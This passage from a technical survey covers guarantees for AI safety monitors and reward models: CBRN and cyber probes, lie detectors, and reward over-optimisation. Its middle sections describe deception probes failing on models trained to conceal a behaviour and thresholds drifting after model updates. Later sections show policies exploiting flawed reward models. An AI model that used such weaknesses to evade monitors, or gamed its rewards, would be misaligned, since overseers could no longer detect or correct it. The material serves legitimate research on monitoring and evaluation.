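Developers can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm only triggers a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct.

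In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read all layers did better than probes that read fewer. Reading more layers adds many weights but raises the norm bound only modestly. If each of 46 layers contributes a vector of length 1, the combined vector has length $\sqrt{46}$, so for the same weight norm the bound is 6.8 times larger than for one layer. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data because more examples did not improve the probe, which suggests that estimation error was no longer its main limitation.

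Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report similar experience at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained with AdamW for 1,000 passes over the data and saw little or no overfitting on validation sets. They chose the threshold by minimising a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as misses. The probes had much more trouble with inputs far longer than those in training.

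| Probe | Misses, short inputs | Misses, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. Training it on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe in the last row was trained only on short inputs. It computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

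Averaging over a long input can make positives and negatives hard to separate, as with two answers whose hidden states are nearly identical. If one token in a thousand carries the property and its activation changes by 1, the average changes by 0.001. Separating the two averages by a margin of 0.1 on each side then requires a norm of 200. Using the highest window score instead of the average avoids this, and for a linear probe it adds only logarithmic factors to the norm bound.

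### Data unlike the training set

Norm bounds do not cover the failure on long inputs, because they assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless inputs are used as negatives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers built from language models flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder science test. A guarantee derived from one of these sets would not apply to the other.

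Some probes transfer well. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a mistake could cause serious harm. On six datasets of a different kind, the average AUROC was above 0.91, and adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved performance. But they removed ambiguous cases from the training and test data, so fewer examples were close to the threshold than would be in use. They also found that one alarming word could cause a false positive. A probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes.

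*Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes for detecting when a language model mixes up which fact belongs to which entity. The researchers kept each probe fixed while changing the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information. The probes outperformed the models' own confidence by an average of 0.100 across six models.

Lie detectors have transferred less well. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared models prompted to lie with models trained to conceal a behaviour. For two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. They also corrected an error in how an earlier, widely cited study had set its threshold, which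 lowered that study's detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Probes may transfer poorly partly because deception is several properties. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single probe for all types of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because anyone deploying a monitor would have to choose the probes before seeing the results.

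### Is the property readable, and are the labels right?

A linear probe can detect a property only if some direction in the activations represents it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested for such a direction by comparing linear probes with small two-layer networks. On data like the training set, the linear probe for a one-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.999 and the network 1.000, so a nonlinear monitor could gain almost nothing. The probes were still fragile when the style of the responses changed.

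Lying could easily fail this test. A model lies when it asserts something it believes is false, so lying is a mismatch between assertion and belief. Suppose the activations represent only whether the model says "yes" and whether it believes "yes". Two of the four combinations are lies, and no linear probe can classify more than three of the four correctly, however large its norm. A linear probe can classify all four only if the model also computes the mismatch and represents it separately. For their best probe, Cooney and colleagues first ask the model whether it has just lied, which may encourage it to do this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes their hypothesis that the question makes the lie more salient in the activations.

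The labels can also be wrong. Because natural examples of deception are scarce, researchers stage them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model told to play a liar may just be acting a part, and that a model trained to give false answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex. In other cases the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so its false answer is honest. A probe can predict such labels perfectly without detecting strategic deception, because a norm bound only guarantees how well the probe predicts the labels.

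Staged examples also tend to resemble each other. A probe trained on honest and false answers about 12 geography facts in *Rift* (2026) perfectly separated the two in science and history, but *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template of the staged lies. Cooney and colleagues' 3,000 responses for tuning detectors came from only 20 system prompts, so the effective $n$ could be as low as 20.

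### When the monitored model changes

A probe reads the activations of one model, which developers regularly update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on at most about 600 examples each and kept them fixed while changing the model. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least. New probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered most of the loss, so the property could usually still be read from the activations, but along a different direction.

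AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay stable while the error rates at a fixed threshold change substantially. Shire and Kim set probe thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and then replaced the monitored model with a later version, in 18 combinations of update and dataset. False alarms at least doubled in ten cases and at least halved in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. After another Mistral update, the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%.

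If an update adds the same vector $v$ to every activation, all the scores of a linear monitor with weights $w$ change by $w\cdot v$. Their order stays the same, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can change. Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. Raising every score by 0.05 increases the rate to 14%. A cap on the norm of $w$ doesn't prevent this. Halving the weights and the threshold halves the shift, but it also halves the spread of the scores, so the rate still rises to 14%.

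Duan prefers to repair the probe by mapping the new activations back to the old ones using unlabelled inputs, which restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, and that resetting the threshold worked better. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores, which brought the average false-alarm rate to within 4% of its target in the first group of nine cases. Resetting the threshold needs no new labels, but measuring how many positives the probe now misses requires labelled positives.

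## Testing whether the bound predicts anything about the trained network

A norm-based guarantee can be mathematically correct but useless for judging a trained network. Developers can check a guarantee by computing its value, comparing that value with the error on held-out data, and seeing whether it ranks several trained networks correctly.

For example, the margin bound guaranteed that the three-layer reward model with a norm budget of 8 misorders at most about 26% of new pairs. Random guessing misorders 50%, so the bound is not vacuous. If the network misorders 12% of a large held-out set, the guarantee holds, but the bound is 14 percentage points above the measured error. If the network instead misorders 35% of that set, one of the bound's assumptions almost certainly failed. For instance, the training comparisons might be correlated, or the held-out pairs might come from a different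 distribution.

A loose bound could still help developers choose between networks if it were too high by a similar factor for all of them. Several large experiments have tested this on image classifiers.

### Real labels and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested their spectral bound by training AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random ones, without weight decay or normalisation layers. During training, the product of the spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

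They then divided each training example's margin by the complexity term in the bound. The raw margins looked similar for real and random labels, but the scaled margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The scaled margins were much larger for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-100, however, they were about the same as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can learn real patterns from CIFAR-100 but not from random labels.

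Weight decay had no visible effect on the scaled margins. This fits its small effect on test error, but it also means developers can't assume weight decay will improve the guarantee.

Developers can run the same check on a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected completions in each comparison with probability one half, then retraining to a similar training loss. The norm divided by the margin should be clearly higher than with the original labels. This test is easier to pass than one that matches the choice developers face in practice, which is between networks that all learned from real labels.

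### Networks that differ in one setting

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values each of batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same low training loss, so that differences in training loss would not explain differences in the generalisation gap.

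They ranked the networks by each of about 40 complexity measures and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each ranking with the ranking by generalization gap. They also computed $\tau$ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results. A measure that succeeds by tracking a single setting scores lower on this average. For example, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36 overall but 0.11 on the average.

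| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

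The spectral bound's correlation with the gap between training and test error was negative for all seven settings, from $-0.07$ for weight decay to $-0.91$ for depth, so a developer who picked networks by the bound would have tended to pick those that generalised worse. For dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the correlation was $-0.76$. More dropout usually narrows that gap, but in these networks it seems to have increased the norms.

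The path norm did much better. It combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output, so rescaling a single unit changes the product norm but not the path norm. This may partly explain the difference. Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss, gave the best rankings.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that averages hide a measure's failures. The researchers compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of experiments, using CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. The two networks in a pair differed in learning rate, depth, width, training set size or dataset. For each change, the researchers recorded how often, across runs with different random seeds, a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap. They left out changes whose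 effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

For each of the 24 measures, there was at least one change for which the measure was wrong in every run. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiment the spectral bound had a correlation of $-0.67$ for learning rate. The two studies are not directly comparable, because most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout and Dziugaite and colleagues' networks did not. Still, a measure that works under one training recipe may not work under another.

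To test a bound on reward models, developers should likewise change one setting at a time, repeat each run with several seeds, and report the worst result as well as the average. They also need enough held-out data to rank the models correctly. If two reward models are each about 75% accurate, and each is tested on its own set of 10,000 held-out pairs, their accuracies have to differ by about 1.2 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from noise.

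### Bounds that grow with more data

A norm measured after training can grow with the sample size $n$, which can offset the $1/\sqrt n$ factor in a bound. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training each network when it classified 99% of its training set correctly with a margin of at least 10.

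Test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The spectral bound and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues therefore increased at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by 63% but make the bound nearly five times larger.

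Networks trained from the same initial weights on two independent samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew, so measuring distance from a better reference point would not have stopped the bounds from growing. The growth was less of a problem with larger batches, so it depends on how developers train the network. Dziugaite and colleagues also found that some bounds based on Frobenius norms grew with the sample, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.

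If developers fix a norm budget in advance, the norm term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but more training examples may fall short of the margin, which would increase the bound's other term. Developers can check for this by training on a quarter, half and all of the data and plotting the full bound next to the held-out error.

### A task on which every two-sided bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, a technique that bounds the largest gap between training and population risk over a whole class of functions. They prove that no such bound is useful for their main example, a linear classifier with almost no test error.

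Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part is a random vector, unrelated to the label, with a squared length of about 32. The learner starts with weights of zero and adds $yx$ for each training example $x$.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. The table gives the classifier's score times the true label, so a positive number means a correct answer.

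| Data | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training examples | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The weights also contain each training example's noise part, which contributes its squared length of 32. New noise vectors are almost perpendicular to those in the weights, so they rarely change the answer, and the test error is about 0.004%. Reversing the noise in the training examples makes the classifier get all of them wrong.

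Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is just as likely as the original. Uniform convergence therefore fails even for the smallest sensible class, which contains only the functions that the learner produces from typical samples. Suppose the typical samples have a total probability of 95%. Then a sample and its reversed copy are both typical with a probability of at least 90%. When they are, the class contains the function learned from the reversed copy, which has almost no population error but gets every example in the original sample wrong. The largest gap between sample error and population error is therefore close to 1, even though every function in the class has almost no population error.

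The norm bound fails here too. The weights have norm about $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so the margin bound for linear functions adds about 190 percentage points at any sample size. Capping the norm would not help, because no weights with a much smaller norm reach the same margin on this data.

A similar failure occurs in a trained ReLU network. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

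### Replies to the counterexample

In the linear example, the gap is in the harmless direction, because the training error on the reversed sample is much higher than the population error. A guarantee only needs to rule out a population error much higher than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. They add that existing techniques are two-sided and would be difficult to make one-sided.

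Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, propose considering only functions that fit the sample perfectly. This removes the problem in the linear example, because the learned function does not fit the reversed sample. They study a linear regression with noisy labels and more coefficients than examples, where the lowest-norm perfect fit is known to approach the lowest possible error. Bounding the error of only the perfect fits within a norm budget can explain this success, while bounding the two-sided gap over all functions within the budget cannot show any learning. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this approach to show that, in linear regression, all perfect fits with a sufficiently low norm generalise, not just the one with the lowest.

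Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a simpler function $q$ that behaves much like the learned function $\hat f$. They split the expected gap into three parts, using averages of

$$R(\hat f)-\hat R_n(\hat f)=[R(\hat f)-R(q)]+[R(q)-\hat R_n(q)]+[\hat R_n(q)-\hat R_n(\hat f)].$$

Only the second bracket needs a uniform bound. In the linear example, $q$ could be the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This $q$ makes no errors on the training sample or new data, so the second and third brackets are zero and the first is 0.004%. If there are few signal coordinates, $q$ also belongs to a small class with a useful bound.

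Constructing this $q$, however, requires knowing which coordinates are noise. In a regression problem, Negrea and colleagues use the solution that training would have found if the labels had contained no noise. Developers cannot compute that solution from real data. The replies show that uniform convergence can still explain why some networks generalise, but they don't give a numerical bound for a trained reward model. Perfect fits are also a poor model of preference learning, because fitting every comparison would usually mean memorising raters' mistakes.

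### Why a tight bound needs an assumption

Even a better bound would be loose in some cases if it depended only on the training set and the network. Suppose the network fits its training labels perfectly. The true labels might agree with the network everywhere, or they might agree on the training set and differ on 25% of other inputs. The bound is the same in both cases. To be valid in the second case, it must be at least 25%, so it is at least 25 percentage points too high in the first.

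*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument precise. If a class has a VC dimension of at least twice the sample size, no estimate of this kind can reliably come within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error for every learning algorithm and distribution. Such estimates fail on a sizable share of distributions. If an algorithm learns certain rich sets of functions well, even an estimate that takes the algorithm into account cannot be tight for every distribution.

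Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result applies to spectral and Frobenius bounds for large networks, but acknowledge that others interpret it differently. The result does not rule out tight bounds under assumptions about the data or the algorithm. For a norm budget, the natural assumption is that a low-norm network can fit the target function with a good margin. If a small budget and a margin requirement also prevent the class from fitting arbitrary labels, the theorem no longer applies to the networks that developers accept.

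### When the inputs change

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether complexity measures remain useful on altered images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used each measure to predict which network in each of 26 sets would have the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. Scores range from 0, if the network picked was always the best in its set, to 1, if it was always the worst.

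The best sharpness measure scored 0.132, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input scored 0.135. Accuracy on ordinary validation images scored 0.178, and a random choice scored 0.394. With only 26 sets, the uncertainty ranges of the three best selectors overlap heavily. Norm and margin measures had mixed results.

The input gradient is related to the Lipschitz constant, but it measures steepness at real images, whereas a product of spectral norms limits it at every possible input. The input gradient's good result suggests that local sensitivity could be more informative than a global limit. The benchmark has no language models, though. A network can also have a small drop in accuracy because its training accuracy was low, so Nakai and colleagues do not claim that these measures find the network with the highest accuracy on altered images.

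### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. Developers fix a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data and choose another distribution $Q$ after training. A standard version guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the average error under $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_n(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

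where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Suppose $P$ adds normal noise of standard deviation $s$ to each pretrained weight, and $Q$ adds the same noise to each trained weight. The divergence is then $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2s^2)$, where $w$ contains all the trained weights and $w_0$ all the pretrained ones.

If training moves the weights by a total distance of 0.5 and the network still works with noise of 0.005 per weight, the divergence is 5,000. With 100,000 independent comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound adds about 16 percentage points to the training error of the noisy network. If the network tolerated twice as much noise, the bound would add about 8 points. The formula has no product over layers, although a deep network may tolerate less noise.

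This connects PAC-Bayes bounds to sharpness, which gave the best rankings in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Jiang and colleagues also describe how Dziugaite and Roy earlier obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks by optimising $Q$ to minimise the bound. The guarantee covers the noisy network, so developers who deploy the trained weights without noise need a further argument.

### Compression bounds and a fine-tuned language model

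A compression bound uses the length of the shortest available description of the trained network. If developers can store the update to a pretrained reward model in 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, there are at most $2^{8{,}000}$ updates of that length. The bound for a finite list then applies and adds about 17 percentage points for 100,000 comparisons. The pretrained weights do not count toward the length, as long as they are independent of the comparisons.

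In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this idea to Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database query tasks whose answers a program can check. The datasets ranged from about 440,000 to 2.5 million examples.

They first trained a teacher model with ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using an update with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible. The added term in the bound grows with the square root of the description length, so without this compression it would have been about 120 times larger.

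Sampling creates a further difficulty because it lets a language model give different answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Alur and Kang rewrite sampling as a fixed function of the prompt, the weights and a set of random numbers whose distribution does not depend on the weights. The compression argument then works as it would for a deterministic model.

The resulting guarantees were 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the accuracy of the original model. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning of the same model gave vacuous bounds. The guarantees concern the accuracy of a policy, but the method could also suit a reward model, whose scores need no sampling. The guarantees apply only to new tasks from the training distribution, and nobody knows whether such extreme compression would work for much larger models.

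### A held-out test set

For a fixed reward model and 10,000 independent held-out pairs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. If the measured accuracy is about 90%, the normal approximation gives a smaller margin of about 0.6 points.

| Guarantee | Data | Percentage points added | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
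| Norm bound with a budget of 8 and a margin of 2 | 100,000 training pairs | 16 | Every network within the budget |
| PAC-Bayes bound in the example above | 100,000 training pairs | 16 | A network with noisy weights |
| Compression bound for 1,000 bytes | 100,000 training pairs | 17 | Every update of that length |
| Held-out test | 10,000 test pairs | 1.4 | One fixed network |

The points in the first three rows are added to a training error. For the norm bound, that error includes correctly ordered pairs that fall short of the margin. This norm bound would need about 13 million training pairs to match the held-out figure of 1.4 points.

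A held-out test also gives a tighter guarantee than the bounds for the fine-tuned language model. To save computation, Zhu, Alur and Kang estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 prompts, which alone adds 2.2 points to their bound. A fresh test set of 4,096 prompts would guarantee that the true accuracy is at most 1.9 points below the measured accuracy, with no term for compression. Zhu, Alur and Kang make a similar observation about labelled data from a new distribution, where the bound for a fixed model needs only a Hoeffding term.

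### What a norm bound adds

A test set measures one network after training and gives little insight into why it generalises. If the norm budget is fixed in advance, developers can also use the bound to make predictions before collecting any comparisons. For example, they can calculate that four times as much data will halve the norm term, or that doubling the budget will double it. The experiments on image classifiers are a reason to check these predictions against held-out error before relying on them.

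A norm bound also covers every network within the budget at once, however developers search among them. This adds little when developers use a held-out set to compare candidates they trained without looking at it, because the set loses little precision even with many candidates. It matters more when they repeatedly use test results to decide what to train next, because the simple calculation for a fixed list of candidates no longer applies. It also matters when they have too few labelled examples to set any aside, although a norm bound is then likely to be vacuous.

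The bound's clearest advantage is that it applies to inputs outside the test set. If a network has a product norm of 8, moving its input by 0.1 can change its score by at most 0.8. This limit holds for every input, which no finite test set can establish. But it limits only how quickly the score can change, so the score may still be wrong.

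## When a policy is optimised against the learned model

Training a policy against a reward model undermines the model's guarantees, because the policy moves away from the training distribution towards whatever outputs have high learned rewards. Some of these outputs are good, but the reward model overrates others. An overrated output that is rare in the training distribution barely affects the reward model's average error there, but the policy can make it common.

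*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, in which the learned reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature.

| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks A above B correctly, and 98% of outputs are A or B. But it gives the highest reward to C, the worst output.

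Developers usually restrain the policy with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. They train it to maximise its average learned reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy before this stage of training. The next table describes the policy that solves this problem exactly.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
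|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, but true quality rises at first and then falls well below its starting value, a pattern called over-optimisation.

### Measurements with a gold reward model

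Measuring over-optimisation means judging a policy's outputs at many stages of training, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and its scores were later treated as the true quality of the policy's outputs. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold reward rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence between them, then levelled off or fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

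In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models. They swapped 25% of the labels to make them more realistic, since human raters often disagree at least this much. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They optimised with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 8.4 nats at $n = 12{,}500$. Both methods led to over-optimisation when they used a single reward model.

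In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the highest gold reward depends on the number of comparisons $M$. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples for each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse.

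The theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so at best it picks the highest of $2M$ draws. This limits its gain to $\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}$ standard deviations. A separate argument limits the gain to $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations when the KL divergence is $D$. With 100,000 comparisons, the first limit is 4.9, so increasing the KL divergence beyond about 12 nats does not raise the overall limit. Doubling the data raises the first limit to 5.1. However, under this theory, comparisons provide no information about responses that raters have not seen. Developers train reward models to score such responses, so the good fit may have another explanation.

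The gold score can fall a long way after its peak. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Both experiments used rubrics for the reward, so a policy can exploit rewards that don't come from a trained reward model.

A decline is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-$n$ sampling does no harm if the learned reward is too high by the same amount everywhere. For the sampling to do harm, the errors have to favour some outputs over others.

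Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured where those errors occur. They called a response "supported" if every token in it was possible under the distribution of the reward model's training data. They trained their reward model with the text loss of Yang and colleagues. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew as training of the policy continued.

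### What a Lipschitz bound still gives

A Lipschitz bound holds for every input, so it still applies after the policy has moved. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the true reward. Suppose the error on some output $x$ is at most $e$, and a new output $x'$ lies at a distance $\rho$ from it. Then

$$|\hat r(x')-r^*(x')|\le|\hat r(x')-\hat r(x)|+|\hat r(x)-r^*(x)|+|r^*(x)-r^*(x')|\le e+(L_{\text{model}}+L_{\text{target}})\,\rho.$$

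If the error is 0.1, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the distance is 0.5, the error at the new output is at most 1.1. The inequality also holds for average errors, which are what the statistical guarantees bound. If the average error on the training distribution is 0.1, and developers can pair the policy's outputs with training outputs that are 0.5 away on average, the average error on the policy's outputs is at most 1.1.

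A norm budget limits only $L_{\text{model}}$. Without a limit on $L_{\text{target}}$ as well, the inequality does not bound the model's error, because a network that always outputs zero has $L_{\text{model}} = 0$ and can still be wrong by any amount. For the close pairs discussed earlier, whose rewards should differ by 2 over a distance of 0.01, $L_{\text{target}}$ is at least 200, which raises the bound on the error from 1.1 to at least 100.6.

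Even when $L_{\text{target}}$ is known, the network's constant is of limited use. If $L_{\text{target}}=1$, moving an output by 0.5 lowers its true reward by at most 0.5, whichever reward model the developers use. Developers also can't use the inequality to show that $x'$ is better than $x$. The learned reward can rise by at most $L_{\text{model}}\,\rho=0.5$ from $x$ to $x'$, and errors of 0.1 and 1.1 at the two outputs could account for a rise of 1.2, so the whole increase could be due to error. Developers could certify an improvement over the reference policy only if the new outputs lay close to training outputs that they already knew to be better.

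### Separating scale from shape

A smaller norm budget often makes all rewards smaller, which can look like protection against over-optimisation. To see why it may not be, we can rewrite what the policy maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. It depends on the rewards and the penalty only through $r/\beta$, so halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

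In the three-output example at $\beta=0.005$, halving the rewards has exactly the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Either change gives the policy in the row for $\beta=0.01$ and raises true quality from 0.55 to 0.78. Developers who halved the rewards with a norm cap might mistakenly conclude that the cap had made the reward model more reliable.

The earlier projection divided every output of the reward model by 3.54. If the reward model is not trained further, this is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by 3.54. It has no effect on best-of-$n$ sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. It also has no effect if the policy's training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as some do.

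A cap must change the shape of the reward, meaning the relative sizes of the differences between outputs, to achieve anything that $\beta$ cannot. Training under a cap changes the shape because the network must use its limited norm on the differences that reduce the loss most. The new shape may be worse, as in the earlier example of a low-norm head, where nearly all of the reward difference came from the format of the answer instead of its correctness.

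Experiments on norm caps therefore need to control for scale. Developers could train policies against a capped and an uncapped reward model at several values of $\beta$, then plot gold reward against KL divergence for each. If the curves coincide, the cap changed only the scale. Best-of-$n$ sampling can test this with less compute, since any difference in its results must come from a change in ranking.

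### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

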